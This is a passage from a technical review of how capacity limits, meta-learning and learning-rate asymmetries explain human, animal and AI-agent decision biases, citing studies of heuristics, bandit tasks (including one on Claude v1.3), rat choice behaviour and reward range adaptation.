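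In 1992, Griffin and Tversky gave people twelve results of this kind and estimated how much weight they put on the strength of the evidence (the lead as a share of all spins) and on the number of spins. Bayes' rule again sets both weights to 1, but people's were 0.81 and 0.31. By these weights, ten heads in seventeen moves people's log-odds only 42% as far as three in three. The learned-inference network's weights were 0.67 and 0.48, which raise that figure to 72%. Strength explained more of the variation in the right answers than the number of spins did, across coins in general and especially in Griffin and Tversky's set, so a small network does better by weighting strength more heavily.

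A reanalysis of an experiment with 117 people helps distinguish the effects of limited capacity from those of a learned prior. Participants predicted the payoffs of ten slot machines, guessing ten times for each. The machines' average payoffs had a standard deviation of 6 for one group and 12 for the other. The second group revised their guesses more after each payoff, as the insect formula predicts, but they also revised more when the formula gave the same revision for both groups. A Bayesian model that had to learn the two spreads from experience didn't show this extra difference, while a network with two hidden units did. However, the network's revisions levelled off after very surprising payoffs, unlike people's.

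Limited capacity also makes a network's errors worse when the questions change. Dasgupta trained networks on questions whose answers were mostly high probabilities. The networks' answers had a correlation of 0.78 with the correct ones on new questions of the same kind, but only 0.14 on questions whose answers were mostly low probabilities. In 2017, Cohen and colleagues found a similar drop in people when medical and other everyday problems used unrealistic probabilities.

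### Choosing by one reason or by counting

Limited capacity can also produce simple rules for choosing between options. Suppose one film has better ratings and another has an Oscar and a famous director. If ratings are the best guide, someone who decides by one reason picks the first film, while someone who uses equal weighting picks the second because it has two points in its favor rather than one. Psychologists have long debated when people use such rules and where the rules come from.

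Binz, Gershman and colleagues, in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, trained recurrent networks to make this kind of choice. Each task had ten trials with two options, each described by four numbers, or features. A hidden set of weights, the same for all ten trials, determined how much each feature mattered, and some noise decided close cases. After each choice the network found out which option was better. Without a capacity limit, a network trained this way should approximate Bayesian inference, for the reasons given earlier. Binz and colleagues added a penalty:

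$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} -\log p(c_{t+1}\mid x_{t+1}, \lambda_t, \Theta)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(\Theta)\,\|\,p(\Theta)\,\right]$$

The first part is the prediction loss, where $c$ indicates which option was better, $x$ is the difference between the options' features, $\lambda_t$ is what the network has inferred about the feature weights after $t$ trials, and $\Theta$ are the network's own weights. The second part is the description length, the amount of information needed to store the network. Training produces a distribution $q$ over values of $\Theta$ instead of a single value, and storing $q$ takes more information the further it is from a fixed starting distribution $p$.

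For example, if $p$ is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, storing a weight near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01 takes 5.9 bits, while a standard deviation of 0.5 takes less than half a bit. Binz and colleagues used a $p$ that favours weights of exactly 0, so under a heavy penalty most of the network's connections disappear.

$\beta$ sets the penalty for each stored bit, and $\beta = 0$ removes the penalty. With $\beta = 0.01$, storing another 100 bits improves the objective only if it lowers the prediction loss over a ten-trial task by more than 1 bit. Dasgupta and colleagues fix the size of their network in advance, whereas here training determines how much to store. The penalty applies to the learning procedure inside the network. It does not directly penalize using four features in a choice, so the objective does not explicitly favor simple rules.

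### Three environments, three rules

Binz and colleagues trained separate networks in three environments. In the first, the features always appeared in order of importance, but a high value could be good or bad. In the second, a high value was always good, but the features appeared in arbitrary order. In the third, the order was arbitrary and a high value could be good or bad. They classified the rule each network had learned by the Gini coefficient of its feature weights, a measure of inequality. For four features, the coefficient is 0 if all have equal weight, 0.25 if the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 0.75 if only one feature counts.

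With $\beta = 0.01$, the networks' Gini coefficients were close to the maximum when the ranking was known and close to 0 when the directions were known. When neither was known, the coefficients covered the whole range, so the networks combined features with different weights from task to task. Networks without the penalty leaned towards the simple rules in the first few trials and then moved to weighted combinations. The simple rules therefore required both a suitable environment and a limit on storage.

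To see why the rules differ, suppose four unrelated features have true weights of 6, 4, 2 and 1. Choosing by the most important feature agrees with the full weighted sum in 79% of pairs, and adding up all four with equal weight agrees in 83%. If the agent knows the ranking but not the directions, it has to learn one direction to use the top feature and four to add them all up. If it knows the directions but not the ranking, adding up works from the first trial, whereas a feature picked at random agrees in only 65% of pairs. In both environments, the more exact rule would improve choices a little but require a longer program. If the agent knows neither the ranking nor the directions, neither shortcut is available and it has to learn from the outcomes.

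### The rules people used

Binz and colleagues then ran an experiment for each environment with students at the University of Marburg. The students saw pairs of aliens, described by unlabelled numbers, and predicted which would win a sports competition. Each student did 30 tasks of ten trials and received feedback after each trial.

| What students knew | Students | Correct choices | Best-fitting account |
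|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of four features | 28 | 68% | One reason: 23 (82%) |
| Direction of four features | 24 | 74% | Equal weighting: 24 (100%) |
| Neither, with two features | 27 | 72% | Bounded network: 22 (81%) |

Of the other five students in the first experiment, two seemed to be guessing and the remaining three each fitted a different model. In the last experiment, three students fitted an ideal Bayesian observer best and two fitted equal weighting. Binz and colleagues left the bounded network out of the individual comparisons in the first two experiments because its predictions largely match the simple rule's. When they added it and pooled all students, it fitted better than any other model in all three experiments. With known directions, for example, it explained why students did well on the first trial, before any feedback.

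This result is striking because earlier studies had found people using such rules mainly when they had to spend time, money or effort to get information. In these experiments, all the numbers were already on the screen. Still, several aspects of the design make the percentages less decisive than they look. Students were told either that the features were in order of how well they predicted the winner or that higher values were always better. They could have taken this as a hint about what to do, even without a capacity limit. The ideal observer didn't use this information, which put it at a disadvantage. The last experiment also had only two features, because many students had performed near chance with four, so it differs from the others in the number of features as well as in what students knew.

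The students improved within tasks but not from one task to the next, and they used the same rule throughout. Binz and colleagues take this to mean that people had acquired their way of learning before the experiment. They leave open whether it came from evolution or experience.

In 2022, Binz and Schulz extended the approach to exploration in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, putting the same kind of penalty on meta-RL agents that choose between uncertain rewards. The resulting agents fitted human exploration better than several standard algorithms. Shortening the description length made the agents behave more like patients with brain lesions, and lengthening it reproduced changes that occur during adolescence. These comparisons are useful because capacity varies in the people as well as in the agents, although lesions and adolescence also change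 many other things.

### Can a capacity limit explain anything?

The earlier worry that a theorist can find a limit to fit almost any behaviour also applies to these networks. Binz and colleagues fitted $\beta$ separately to each student. Dasgupta used one hidden unit for most simulations, two for the urn review because one fitted visibly worse, and ten for a task with twelve possible answers. The theorist also chooses the training questions. For the urn review, the network trained on a mix of the experiments' own questions and random ones, but nobody knows what mix of questions the participants had met in their lives.

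The reply is that the limit determines how much an agent gets wrong, but which errors it makes depends on the environment. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.01, the same kind of network learned a different rule in each of three environments. A network with one hidden unit showed base-rate neglect after one set of questions and conservatism after another. Dasgupta's *Précis for Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* presents this as an advantage over theories that assign a separate rule to each error, because those theories don't explain why people use a given rule in one situation and not another. The account's predictions could also have failed, since no value of $\beta$ would have explained the result if students who knew only the directions had relied on one feature.

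This answers the objection for the direction of an error, but only partly for its size. The prediction for the urn experiment was right about which group would put more weight on the prior, but off by a factor of five on how much more. A stricter test would estimate a person's $\beta$ in one environment and use it, unchanged, to predict the same person's choices in another. Students with a higher fitted $\beta$ also responded faster in all three experiments, which is some evidence that $\beta$ measures something real, because response times were not used to fit it.

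Another way to test the account is to reduce people's capacity directly. In a 2003 experiment, Bröder and Schiffer found that 72% of people under a heavy memory load decided by the best available reason, compared with 56% without the load. A capacity limit predicts a difference in this direction. But Parpart and colleagues offer a rival explanation, which derives simple rules from very strong priors without any penalty on computation. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from choices alone, because the penalty in Binz and colleagues' objective also pulls towards a prior over networks. An effect of memory load favours the capacity account, since a load shouldn't change what someone believes about the world.

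*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. A fixed weight below 1 on evidence can't produce this pattern, because it shrinks the effect of weak and strong evidence alike. An agent that gives similar answers to both can produce it, like the one at the start of this section that says 79% whether it should say 60% or 90%. Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's uncertainty about how strong a signal is, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that people have limited capacity.

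In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making* (2025), Jagadish and colleagues trained networks on everyday problems generated by a language model. The networks predicted people's choices better than several established models did. Generating the training tasks this way prevents researchers from picking the mix of tasks to suit the result, although the generated problems may differ from those people actually face.

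## Unequal learning from good and bad outcomes, and habits carried over

The learner in the bumblebee example adjusted its estimate of a flower by the same fraction of each surprise, whether the flower gave more or less nectar than expected. People often adjust more after a good surprise than after a bad one. Some trained agents do the same, or at least choose as if they did.

### Where unequal rates lead

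Psychologists call the bumblebee's rule the Rescorla–Wagner update, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1972. A common extension gives it separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected:

$$V \leftarrow V + \begin{cases}\eta^{+}\,(r-V) & \text{if } r>V\\ \eta^{-}\,(r-V) & \text{if } r<V\end{cases}$$

Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. A win raises the estimate by $\eta^{+}(1-V)$ and a loss lowers it by $\eta^{-}V$. The estimate stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall, so that $p\,\eta^{+}(1-V) = (1-p)\,\eta^{-}V$. Rearranging gives

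$$\frac{V^*}{1-V^*} = \frac{\eta^{+}}{\eta^{-}}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The learner therefore multiplies the true odds by the ratio of its learning rates. If the machine pays half the time and the rates are 0.3 for good outcomes and 0.1 for bad ones, even odds become three to one and the estimate settles around 0.75 instead of 0.5. With the same rates, the estimate for a machine that pays 10% of the time settles around 0.25.

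Unlike the insect agent's wrong prior, which faded as evidence built up, this error persists because the same two learning rates apply to every new outcome. The learner loses reward when one of the options is something it didn't learn about by trial and error. For example, if it can choose between the 50% machine and a sure 0.60, it picks the machine and loses 0.10 on average each time. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a review, reports that the same asymmetry appears across many tasks and several species and leads to over-optimistic expectations.

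### Three slot-machine tasks

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, looked for this asymmetry in Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic language model. They had it play slot-machine games in text. In each prompt, they listed the results so far and asked which of two machines to play next. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the results in the prompt. The researchers then fitted versions of the update rule to its choices, as psychologists do with people's choices.

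In one task, the model visited four casinos 24 times each and saw only what its chosen machine paid. Every machine had either a 25% or a 75% chance of winning. Over 50 runs, the fitted learning rates averaged 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones. Counting a win as 1, one win at these rates raises an estimate from 0.5 to about 0.94, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring it back to 0.5. People who played the same game in a 2017 experiment showed the same asymmetry, but more weakly.

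Another task also showed Claude what the machine it had not chosen would have paid. Claude learned more from good news about the machine it had chosen and more from bad news about the other one. Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias because both tendencies support the choice already made. An agent that simply favoured good news would learn more from good news about both machines.

The remaining task mixed the model's own plays with lines reporting that "someone else played" a machine. Claude's learning rates for its own plays were 0.35 for wins and 0.08 for losses, but it learned equally from the other player's wins and losses. Chambon and colleagues found both patterns in people in 2020. Kc, Staats and Gino reported a similar result outside the laboratory in 2013. Heart surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but did not favor successes when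 learning from their colleagues.

Schubert and colleagues also used meta-RL to train small networks to play such games for reward. They drew each machine's chance of winning uniformly between 0 and 1, trained the networks for 5,000 episodes, then froze the weights. These agents earned more than Claude or people and showed the same three patterns. The table gives the average posterior probability of the top-scoring version of the update rule. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises extra parameters.

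| What the agent saw | Winning version of the rule | Rival version | Claude | Meta-RL agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own outcomes | Separate rates for good and bad surprises | One rate | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Own and forgone outcomes | One rate for outcomes that support the choice, one for the rest | Four rates | 0.92 | Also preferred |
| Own and another player's outcomes | Two rates for own plays, one for the other player's | Four rates | 0.77 | 0.85 |

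The agreement is notable because the meta-RL agents never saw human text or choices. Unlike Claude, they could not have learned the asymmetry from what people write. The evidence on language models is more limited because it comes from one old model and one style of prompt.

### How a wrong estimate can earn more

The usual explanation for why such a bias might help is that noise enters at the moment of choice. A distortion that pushes two estimates apart makes this noise less likely to cause a mistake, as with Juechems and colleagues' agents.

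The next table compares four learners that see both machines' outcomes on every play and pick the better machine with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/0.2})$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between a learner's estimates for the two machines. Three of the learners have rates of 0.3 and 0.1, and the win chances come from the task with forgone outcomes. The percentages show how often each learner picks the better machine once its estimates have settled at their average values.

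| Learner | Machines win 10% and 40% | Machines win 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | gap 0.30, picks better 82% | gap 0.30, picks better 82% |
| Learns more from wins | gap 0.42, picks better 89% | gap 0.15, picks better 68% |
| Learns more from losses | gap 0.15, picks better 68% | gap 0.42, picks better 89% |
| Learns more from whatever supports its choice | gap 0.60, picks better 95% | gap 0.60, picks better 95% |

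Cazé and van der Meer showed in 2013 that learning more from wins than from losses helps an agent choose between two machines when wins are rare, but hurts when wins are common. In the second case, the agent's estimates for both machines end up close together, just below 1. Confirmation bias helps in both cases, because it raises the estimate for the machine the agent usually picks and lowers the estimate for the other.

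Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz tested this in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning* (2022), using 45 pairs of win chances, games of up to 1,024 plays, and learning rates from 0.05 to 0.95. They compared the confirmation-biased learner with one that averages every reward it has seen, which is the best method when choices contain no noise. Without noise, the biased learner earned about 0.2% less. At noise settings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 (the table uses 0.2), it earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more. The best ratio between the two learning rates also rose with the noise, from 2 to 7. With very heavy noise, every learner chooses almost at random, so the differences vanish.

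They also took the noise and learning rates that other researchers had fitted to participants in a 2017 experiment, and simulated how well every pair of rates would have performed at each person's noise level. Most people's rates were close to the best pair. This is fairly good evidence that people's confirmation bias is well suited to the noise in their decisions, although the noise and learning rates were both estimated by fitting the same model to the same choices. A wider gap between the options' estimated values should also make decisions quicker, so a biased learner can earn more per minute even when it makes more mistakes. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* extends the argument to groups.

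### When the asymmetry loses reward

A biased learner can get stuck on the worse option. If it starts out with the worse machine, every win there counts heavily and every loss counts little, while the reverse holds for the better machine. Without choice noise, this mistaken ranking can sustain itself once the ratio of the rates exceeds

$$b_{\text{crit}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{+}/(1-p_{+})}{p_{-}/(1-p_{-})}}$$

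where $p_{+}$ and $p_{-}$ are the win chances of the better and worse machines. For machines that win 90% and 10% of the time, the critical ratio is 9, so the learner is fairly safe. For machines at 60% and 50% it is only 1.2.

Exceeding this ratio slightly does little harm. Lefebvre and colleagues simulated two machines with 65% and 35% chances of reward, for which the critical ratio is about 1.9. A learner with learning rates of 0.35 and 0.15, a ratio of 2.3, chose better than an unbiased one. If it mistakenly ranked the worse machine first, the formulas for noise-free choice imply that machine's estimated value would be only 0.11 higher, so a few outcomes could reverse the ranking. With rates of 0.45 and 0.05, the gap would be 0.66. In the simulations, the learner with these rates often kept choosing the worse machine for a long time, and its average earnings fell.

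Reversals also reduce a biased learner's earnings more when choices are precise. Suppose one machine always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and after a long time they swap. Suppose also that learners always choose the machine with the higher estimate. A biased learner, with a rate of 0.3 for outcomes that confirm its choice and 0.1 for outcomes that contradict it, makes seven losing choices before it switches, because both new outcomes contradict its choice and it learns from them at the slower rate. An unbiased learner with a rate of 0.2 makes four. In the simulations with noisy choices, a well-chosen bias still raised earnings in games with one or three reversals and in games where the win chances drifted. Without noise, no biased pair of rates did significantly better than the best unbiased one.

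Tarantola and colleagues estimated people's average rates in 2021 at about 0.15 and 0.05, a ratio of 3. Lefebvre and colleagues note that a fixed ratio this high would lower earnings when choices are precise and the environment changes. They suggest that evolution may have favoured a strong bias because many of our ancestors' important decisions were hurried and therefore noisy, whereas people today can often take their time. This explanation is speculative, but it has the same form as the insect example.

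The explanation is harder to defend when people see only the outcome of their own choice, as in most experiments. The best bias then depends on how common wins are, much as in the second and third rows of the table, but people don't adjust theirs to match. Both Chambon and colleagues and an earlier study by Gershman found similar learning rates whether rewards were common or rare, so people who learn more from wins should earn less than they could when wins are common. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* likewise found the bias in each of its task conditions. One possible answer is that people discount bad outcomes more when they are confident in a choice, but Lefebvre and colleagues leave this to future work.

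The bias can also combine with other errors. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) considers people who see uninformative cues about how painful a stimulus will be. If the cues only change how much pain people feel, their expectations should still become more accurate with practice. If people also learn less from experiences that contradict the cues, their expectations may never become accurate, and the cues' effect can grow.

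### Unequal beliefs, or choices that only look that way

Schubert and colleagues conclude from their meta-RL agents that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks. The mathematics of the training tasks makes this doubtful. When a machine's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best estimate follows the counting rule that the coin network learned. After $n$ plays, one more outcome changes that estimate by

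$$V \leftarrow V + \frac{r-V}{n+3}$$

This is a Rescorla–Wagner update whose learning rate shrinks with experience. At any given moment, the rate is the same for wins and losses and doesn't depend on who played the machine. An agent close to the Bayesian optimum should therefore have even-handed estimates.

The asymmetry might instead come from how the learning rates are fitted. Suppose an agent has won 15 of its 20 plays on one machine and has hardly tried the other. Another loss lowers its estimate from 0.73 to 0.70, so it sensibly stays. A rule with constant learning rates can match this only if its rate for losses is low. Its rate for wins can be high, because the agent stays after a win anyway. The fitted rates then make the agent look optimistic even though its estimates are not. Noise is also a poor explanation for these agents, because the bonus that encouraged random choices early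 in training had fallen to zero by the halfway point.

The fits also don't rule out plain repetition, because an agent that tends to repeat its choices will seem to ignore losses. Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce similar results. Schubert and colleagues accept that some other process might explain their fitted rates, though they say that human experiments have not yet supported a rival account. Researchers could settle the question for trained agents by decoding the estimates directly from the activations, as Mikulik and colleagues did with coins and dice, and checking whether a win changes the estimates more than a loss does.

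*Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data* (2025) uses a neural network, rather than an assumed formula, to infer how mice change their choice rule after each trial as they learn a sensory task over several weeks. The inferred updates differed between correct and error trials. They also depended on earlier trials, which the simple rule does not include.

### An expectation that disappears after an error

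Rats treat successes and errors differently in another way, seemingly because of what an error usually means. In the experiments, a rat hears a sound and chooses one of two sides for a reward. The correct side usually repeats in some blocks of trials and usually alternates in others, so the rat can use the recent pattern as well as the sound.

*Response outcomes gate the impact of expectations on perceptual decisions* measured how strongly the pattern influenced rats' choices. The influence grew with each correct repetition or alternation and levelled off after five to ten of them. A single error then removed almost all of it in every rat, but an unexpected correct response did not. Forgetting during the five-second time-out after an error does not explain the drop, because shorter time-outs made no difference and the rats used the pattern again as soon as they next got a reward.

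With only two options, an error is as informative as a success, because if left was wrong, right was correct. It therefore makes little sense for rats to ignore the pattern after an error. In *Recurrent networks endowed with structural priors explain suboptimal animal behavior* (2023), Molano-Mazón, Shao and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same task. The networks learned to use the pattern after both successes and errors, and outperformed the rats. When the researchers first trained networks on a task with more than two options, the networks learned to ignore the pattern after an error, as rats do.

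A calculation shows why the number of options matters. Suppose the correct option repeats 80% of the time and otherwise switches to another at random. After a success, the agent knows which option was correct, but after an error it knows only that one option was wrong. The table shows how often its best guess about the next trial, made before it hears the sound, is right.

| Number of options | After a success | After an error | Guessing at random |
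|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 45% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 31% | 25% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% | 10% |

With ten options, the pattern is nearly useless after an error, and an agent loses almost nothing by relying on the sound alone. In the wild, a rat that finds no food in one place usually has many other places to look. If it still relies on the sound alone after an error in a two-option task where the sound indicates the correct side 60% of the time, it chooses correctly on 60% of trials that follow an error, when it could reach 80%.

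Not all networks trained on two options kept the pattern after errors. A figure in the abstracts of the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) shows networks whose biases differed after correct and error trials, much as in rats. The abstract describes blocks of 200 trials in which the correct side repeated with a probability of 0.8 or 0.2. So training on many options makes the reset after errors likely, but it may not be the only way to produce it.

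The network results also can't show that rats acquired the habit this way, since nobody knows what mix of choices shaped the rats' behavior. A useful control would train networks on many options but reveal the correct one after every error. If the account is right, these networks should keep using the pattern after errors, because the correct option would no longer be uncertain.

Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024), in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*, point out that animals, unlike freshly initialised networks, bring a lot of experience to a new task. Their networks adopted rat-like strategies only after training on simpler tasks. The habits that carry over can be quite abstract. In *Persistent Impact of Prior Experience on Spatial Learning*, the mazes rats had learned earlier affected how they explored a new one, but a simulation that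 replayed their old sequences of turns could not reproduce their behaviour. The reset after errors seems similarly abstract, because it concerns how much an error reveals and doesn't favour any particular action.

### Repeating choices when payoffs drift

Trained agents also share people's habit of repeating past choices more than the payoffs justify. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, studied this habit on a restless bandit, a task of 300 choices among four slot machines whose payoffs drift over time. The researchers trained 24 designs of recurrent network by meta-RL for 50,000 episodes and kept the design that earned the most. They compared 30 trained copies of it with 31 men who had played the same games.

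The networks and the men earned about the same. To see how each group chose, the researchers fitted 21 models. The one that best described the men gives each machine $i$ the score

$$\hat{\mu}_i + \varphi\,\hat{\sigma}_i + \rho H_i$$

and makes machines with higher scores more likely choices. Here $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the expected payoff, $\hat{\sigma}_i$ is the uncertainty about it, and $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how often and how recently the player chose that machine. The numbers below are medians.

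| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that switched machine | 31.5% | 14.5% |
| Repetition bonus $\rho$ | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| Uncertainty bonus $\varphi$ | 1.32 | −0.23 |
| Choices the fitted model predicted | 67% | 79% |

Suppose two machines have the same expected payoff, but a player has always chosen one of them and is unsure about the other by 5 points. For a typical person, the familiar machine gets a bonus of 9.7 and the uncertain one a bonus of 6.6, so either choice is fairly likely. For a typical network, the familiar machine gets a bonus of 16.6 and the uncertain one a penalty of 1.2.

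The networks therefore repeat choices even more than people do, and they lack the human tendency to try options whose payoffs are uncertain. Neither difference seems to reduce their reward much in this task. Payoffs drift slowly, so a machine that was good recently is probably still good, and checking the others often means accepting a lower payoff. People give up some reward by checking more, but they may find the best machine sooner. Tuzsus and colleagues suggest that people also value information for its own sake, which an agent trained only on reward has no reason to do.

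The networks switched machines mostly after a low reward, and a decoder could use their activations to predict which machine they would switch to with 70% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

These results apply to one network design, chosen for its earnings, and Tuzsus and colleagues say another design might have explored the way people do. The task also makes the uncertainty bonus hard to measure, because players mostly avoid machines that pay badly, so the machines they are least sure about also tend to be the ones they expect to pay least.

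The fits do not show how much repetition contributes to the apparent optimism of other agents. All 21 models updated equally after good and bad surprises, and many included a repetition bonus. The models that Schubert and colleagues fitted had unequal learning rates but no repetition bonus. Researchers could test this by fitting a model with both features to the same agents. If the gap between the learning rates closed, the apparent optimism would be mostly habit.

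## Rewards learned relative to one setting and applied in another

The biased learners in the last section used each payoff unchanged, but learned too much or too little from it. A learner can also change the payoff before learning from it. Suppose someone plays slot machines in two casinos. In the rich casino, one machine pays 10 three times in four and the other pays 10 one time in four. In the poor casino, the chances are the same but the prize is 1. A player who stays in one casino only needs to know which of its two machines is better. But if the player then has to choose between a machine from each casino, the size of the prize also matters, and ignoring it may lead to a bad choice.

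### Dividing by the local range

Range adaptation codes a reward relative to the range of rewards available in its setting:

$$r' = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards in that setting. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0 in both casinos, so an agent that learns the average of $r'$ ends up with values of 0.75 and 0.25 in both. Psychologists detect this with a transfer test. Participants first learn about options in fixed pairs, then choose between options from different pairs, usually without feedback so they can't relearn the values. The table shows how a fully range-adapted agent does.

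| Machines on offer | True average payoffs | Learned values | Agent takes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich 75%, poor 25% | 7.50, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | the rich machine | none |
| Rich 75%, poor 75% | 7.50, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 | either | 3.38 |
| Rich 25%, poor 25% | 2.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | either | 1.13 |
| Rich 25%, poor 75% | 2.50, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 | the poor machine | 1.75 |

Although the agent loses more in the second row, researchers concentrate on the last because forgetting wouldn't make an agent reliably prefer the worse machine. In the second row, an agent might choose at random because it had forgotten which machine was which.

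Rescaling helps when choices are noisy and internal values have a ceiling. Suppose an agent's internal values run from 0 to 10, and it picks the better of two machines with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their values. If it stores the true averages, the gap is 5 in the rich casino and 0.5 in the poor one, so it picks the better machine 99% of the time in the first but only 62% in the second. If it instead stretches each casino's range to fill the whole scale, the gap is 5 in both. Its accuracy in the poor casino then rises to 99%, and it earns 0.19 more per play there.

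But in the last row of the table, the same agent loses about 1.48 more per choice than one that stored the true averages. One such choice cancels the gain from eight plays in the poor casino. If training never mixes the casinos, the agent never incurs this loss, and rescaling is the better policy.

Neurons seem to do something similar. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes cells that encode the value of an offer and adapt so that their full range of activity covers the values currently available. It also notes that if the brain chose between apples and grapes by comparing the activity of their cells, without correcting for this adaptation, an experimenter could produce any preference by changing the ranges. With offers of up to two apples or five grapes, two apples would produce as much activity as five grapes. If the experimenter started offering up to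 ten grapes, two apples would match ten. The paper reports that the brain's decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. In transfer tests, however, people don't fully correct for it.

### What people carry over

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 people learn about four pairs of symbols. Participants could win money with two of the pairs and lose money with the other two, and the amount was either €1 or 10 cents. In each pair, the better symbol gave the good outcome 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Participants then chose between two symbols at a time, covering every possible pairing of the eight, without feedback.

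People picked the better symbol of the 10-cent winning pair, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71% of the choices where it appeared. They picked the worse symbol of the €1 pair, worth 25 cents on average, in only 41%. They also preferred the 7.5-cent symbol when choosing directly between the two. People favoured a symbol that lost 10 cents a quarter of the time over one that won 10 cents a quarter of the time. The losing symbol had been the better one in its pair, so avoiding a loss had come to count as a success.

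People were not fully relative, though. The model that fitted them best learned from a mixture,

$$R = \omega R_{\text{rel}} + (1-\omega) R_{\text{abs}}$$

where $R_{\text{abs}}$ is the payoff in euros and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 for the better outcome in a pair and 0 for the worse one. The average $\omega$ was 0.50. With that weight, the 25-cent symbol has a value of 0.25 and the 7.5-cent symbol a value of about 0.41. Any $\omega$ above 0.26 is enough to reverse the true order, so an agent can keep most of the absolute reward and still get this choice wrong.

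People with a higher weight $\omega$ chose more accurately in the 10-cent pairs but less accurately in the transfer test. Differences in $\omega$ accounted for 19% of the variation between people in accuracy on the 10-cent pairs and 42% on the transfer test. These correlations are partly circular, because Bavard and colleagues estimated $\omega$ from the same choices. Comparing their two experiments gives more independent support for the link between $\omega$ and accuracy in the 10-cent pairs. In one experiment, 20 people saw only the outcome of their own choice, and they were 10 percentage points less accurate in the 10-cent pairs than in the €1 pairs. In the other, 40 people also saw the outcome of the option they hadn't chosen on half the trials. The difference in accuracy was 5 points, and $\omega$ was higher.

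The casino example comes from a larger experiment that Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri published in 2021. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed its data from 800 people, divided among eight versions of the task. Each person made 120 choices between options in the same pair, then 120 between options from different pairs. While learning, people chose the better option 71% of the time when the prize was 10 and 67% when it was 1, so a prize ten times smaller reduced their accuracy only slightly. But when choosing between the poorer option of the rich setting and the better option of the poor one, they chose correctly only 42% of the time. In the other 58% of choices, they gave up 1.75 points on average.

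Neither a learner that tracks true average rewards nor one that fully adapts to the range of rewards would choose this way. With little noise, the first would almost always choose correctly, and the second almost never would.

The bias also depends on what people expect to do with what they learn. According to Molinaro and Collins, Juechems and colleagues found in 2022 that people relied less on relative values after facing choices that mixed options from different settings. This would make sense if people adapt to the mix of choices they face. Hayes and Wedell reduced the bias by occasionally asking people how much an option would pay. The bias was stronger when they instead asked how people felt about the option.

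### A bonus for picking the best

Molinaro and Collins argue that people may not rescale rewards at all. In their example, a customer orders chocolate ice cream, then finds out that the cart also sells pistachio, which the customer likes more. The chocolate is now disappointing. Range adaptation attributes this to a wider range of flavours, whereas Molinaro and Collins attribute it to a missed goal, which was to get the best ice cream available. In their model, people learn from

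$$R = \omega g + (1-\omega) r$$

where $r$ is the payoff and $g$ is an internal reward, equal to 1 if the choice was the best one available and 0 otherwise. With pairs of options that share the same two outcomes, this is mathematically equivalent to the mixture that Bavard and colleagues fitted.

Choices among three options can distinguish the accounts. In Bavard and Palminteri's *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023), some sets contained options paying about 14, 50 and 86. The range formula gives the middle option a value of 0.5, halfway between the other two, but in the transfer test people chose middle options nearly as rarely as the lowest ones. Bavard and Palminteri accounted for this by adding a curve that pushes middle values down. Under the goal account, the middle option does badly because it is never the best in its set. The experiment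 also counts against divisive normalisation, which divides each payoff by the sum of all the payoffs on offer. Adding a 50 to a choice between 14 and 86 would then reduce the value of the 86 from 0.86 to 0.57, while range adaptation leaves it at 1.

Molinaro and Collins designed a more direct test. Fifty people learned about two sets of three options, with average payoffs of 14, 50 and 86 in each set. The three options in each set appeared together 20 times. The middle option also appeared 20 times with only the low option in one set, and 20 times with only the high option in the other. People saw the payoffs of all the options on offer. The two middle options had the same average payoff and came from sets with the same range, so range adaptation over the whole set gives them equal values. However, the middle option that was paired with the low one was the best on offer in half its appearances,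 while the one paired with the high option was never the best.

If the internal reward is worth 86 points and people weight it equally with the payoff, the middle option that sometimes won has a value of 46.5 and the one that never won has a value of 25. (This assumes that people credit an option whenever it was the best on offer, even if they didn't choose it.) When people had to choose between these two options in the transfer test, they picked the one that sometimes won in 76% of cases. They also estimated its value at 56 out of 100 on average, compared with 39 for the other. Both results replicated in a second sample of 55 people.

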